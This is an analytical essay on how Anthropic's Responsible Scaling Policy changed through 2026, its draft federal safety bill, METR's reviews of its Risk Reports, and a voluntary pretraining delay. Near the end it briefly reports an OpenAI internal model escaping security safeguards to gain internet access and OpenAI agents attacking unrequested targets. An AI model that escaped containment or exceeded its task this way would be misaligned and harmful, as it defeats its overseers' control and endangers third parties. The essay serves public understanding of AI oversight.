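Anthropic proposed such rules in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for AI to be regulated like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government able to block or reverse a model's release. He explained that the company had begun with transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and premature rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. He wrote that the risks were now clearly present.

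The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, from Anthropic (2026), set out the details. It would cover companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to:

- test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research
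- publish a risk report at least every six months
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports.

If the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards active, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offered these powers as options, along with checks on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court.

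The framework goes well beyond SB 53, because a company could no longer satisfy the law by keeping weak promises. But the proposed remedies all concern deployment, so unlike version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, the framework would not require anyone to stop training models.

Washington seems to have responded that year more to an AI model than to any company's policy. CSIS reports that Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, prompted the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release, although the order it issued in June was voluntary. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos had also motivated her to back a federal safety bill with Republican Jay Obernolte. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

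In October Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

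An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). But the draft was much weaker on some points. The framework had recommended standards for evaluators, suggested licensing them and warned that developers might shop around for a lenient one. The draft let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

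The framework had also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have left child-safety laws alone but overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a newer Illinois law that requires outside evaluation. Hashim adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

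Involving a court has some merit, because an administration could use the power to block models against a company it dislikes. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thought it was clearly the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. He also praised its provisions on security and automated AI research. But the court would have had to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft also required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

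The draft also reversed the logic of the 2023 policy, version 1.0, under which a worrying test result was enough to hold a model back until Anthropic had the right safeguards. Under the draft, the model would stay available until the government had proved that disaster was imminent. A company can reasonably demand more evidence before the state compels it to hold a model back than before it does so voluntarily, but this gap is very wide and favours the developer. It supports the charge of regulatory capture more than anything in SB 53 does.

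Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. In November, Dario outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The last two would regulate the speed of development, which the June framework had not done. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

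In December he said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that Anthropic's team had gone beyond its intended task by writing it. He also said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

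## Has the promise to hold back proved credible?

Anthropic has revised the Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and it dropped the pause commitment in the fourth revision, in February 2026. The company explains most of the changes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its reasons are often sensible, but Anthropic removed several rules shortly before they would have burdened it.

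### The revisions before 2026

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic retained its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the rules for deciding when it needed them. Staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, rather than run tests fixed in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic doubled the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the old schedule made teams rush. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. Without the buffer, the 2023 calculation no longer showed that a model would stay below the danger level between tests.

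Anthropic had just broken some of these rules. In a review of the policy's first year, the company admitted it had finished its latest tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal in every case and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Three days is trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. Still, it responded to missing a three-month deadline by extending the deadline to six months.

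Anthropic also widened the policy's emergency exception. GovAI points out that version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer, including an ordinary commercial rival, passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Two months later it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The old commitment would have required it to define tests for ASL-4 by then. That same May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, not just those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by employees added little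 to that danger.

Anthropic's activation of the ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that the policy worked. To meet the standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it added the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the safeguards were ready and the cost was reasonable, so Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing its next model.

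### What replaced the pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning that commitment.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that it was high. Washington had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might not be able to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety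 levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic thinks every developer should do from what it will do alone. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely for each of four dangerous abilities: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a misaligned AI, and the automation of research. Anthropic's own promises are more modest. For new kinds of weapons, it recommends security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers. But it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it would apply to more uses of the model.

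The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and grades itself on them. It does not call these goals hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching some unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report estimating the danger that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

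Outside review is required only if a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or family ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

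Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions before proceeding.

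Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one that would put safety under the most pressure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait.

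### The bioweapon example under version 3.4

In the 2023 example, Anthropic had to stop training because its ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. Those safeguards now exist, and Anthropic has promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It could therefore finish training the same model and release it with those safeguards in place.

To recreate the dilemma, suppose the model is more capable. A well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic has its ASL-3 protections, but not the stronger security it recommends for the industry.

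| | Version 1.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops until the required security is ready | May continue |
| Release | Waits for the required deployment safeguards | May go ahead behind protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| Public information | Test results after deployment, "where possible" | A risk analysis on release if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and regular Risk Reports |
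| Outside review | None required below ASL-4 | Required only if the Trust asks, unless the model can also automate research |

Anthropic must still assess the model, and its executives must decide that the risk is justified, but no rule forces them to wait. The two promises to delay don't apply because the danger comes from the model's biological knowledge, not its ability to automate research. While Anthropic uses the model only internally, its biological abilities alone don't trigger a public report.

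Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where no rule requires one, but it has always been free to pause. The 2023 policy mattered because it limited the company's freedom not to pause.

The public does gain some disclosure that version 1.0 did not guarantee. In its next Risk Report after releasing the model, Anthropic would have to discuss whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards met the company's own recommendations.

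### Moving the threshold

In a headline about the 2026 rewrite of the policy, the AI Now Institute accused Anthropic of loosening its pledge so that it could compete with its peers. A company that can rewrite its own rule may do so just when the rule starts to constrain it, and the automated research threshold is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic did this.

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, when the requirement was about to apply, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, so it wasn't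 hiding the issue.

Anthropic then raised the remaining threshold. One way for a model to cross it is through a doubling in the speed of AI progress for which automation is plausibly responsible. Let $r$ be the current speed, $b$ the speed expected without significant help from AI, and $f$ the fastest speed sustained over at least three model generations without such help. The condition on speed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and its replacement in version 3.4, were roughly

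$$r \geq 2b \quad \text{(April)}, \qquad r \geq 2\max(b,f) \quad \text{(July)}.$$

Suppose the fastest earlier speed was 10 points a year on some measure of ability. A chip shortage would have cut this to 6, but help from AI raises it to 13. The model has then crossed the April rule's threshold of 12 but is well short of the July rule's threshold of 20.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. It wants the threshold to catch self-reinforcing, accelerating AI progress, and progress might stay steady if AI is mostly offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. But Anthropic made this change while its own development was speeding up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR later estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible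 for much of the gain.

That estimate shows that the choice of baseline matters, but not that Anthropic had crossed either line, since the policy uses a broader measure of ability and a different baseline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

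The burden of proof has moved too. Under version 2.0, staff had to show that a model was far enough from danger. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack this information, and the policy then lets it carry on, where the old rule favoured caution.

### Would a unilateral pause help?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, while the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the others. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has defended the change at length. He works for Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he is not an independent source, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

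The GovAI researchers who studied the rewrite disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because a company facing a ruinous pause has a strong incentive to deny that its model is dangerous. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

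The point about incentives is good but weaker than it seems, because any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to hide violations, and the usual answer is to have somebody else check. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let outside evaluators decide when it applied. That would not have solved the problem of careless competitors, which is the strongest argument for version 3.

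How far a pause sets a company back depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. So at least one major rival will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it, though short delays are weak evidence of whether anyone would tolerate a long one.

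### Can outsiders check the reports?

The other half of the defence is that disclosure and outside review can replace a hard rule, and there is some evidence for this. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report and expected the company to update the public version in line with changes covered in the revised review.

The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. It had activated the ASL-3 safeguards only fifteen months before, so the gap is an embarrassing failure in the protections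 that version 3 firmly promises to maintain. Outsiders might never have heard about such a failure without a Risk Report.

METR researchers gave a mixed verdict on the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

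This reassurance is fragile, because Anthropic is working hard to remove the limits on its models' capabilities, and testing may not show when those limits are gone. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 that June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

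The October review was also less independent than the full reviews described in the policy. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication process. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions.

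Outside review is therefore getting better at finding problems, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model if reviewers find its case inadequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can proceed over the objection.

### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic did hold back a model that customers wanted. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Dario Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. This is evidence of restraint and supports Daniela's account of the decision. But this decision, the company's best-known of its kind, concerned the danger of hacking, and version 3 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. GovAI notes that the rewrite removed the earlier references to them.

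Dario was defending the race to the top while critics were attacking Anthropic over its draft safety bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his response to one of them, Nathan Calvin, who objected that the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to block. Past restraint is a weak answer to that objection, since laws matter most when a company stops restraining itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

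By then Dario Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the company had begun working with some by November.

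He also wrote that pausing or slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the policy his company published that year, though it is possible, because the policy called for a pause only when a model became dangerous, and Anthropic would have spent the pause building the missing safeguards.

On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety-related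 projects. The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

This looks a lot like what Anthropic promised in 2023. It judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and put off training until they improved. It did so alone, nine months after dropping the rule that might have required the delay. That counts against the most cynical explanation for dropping the rule, that Anthropic never meant to slow down.

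The delay may also have used up much of Anthropic's lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month's lead to use for a pause. If its lead is already that small, a six-week delay would take up all of it. Investors seemed untroubled, though. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only eleven days earlier, rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but it gives no sign that shareholders punished the company for a short delay.

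A voluntary delay is harder to check than a promised one. Dario said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but the paragraph announcing the delay specifies no test the company must pass. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether Anthropic met its higher standard.
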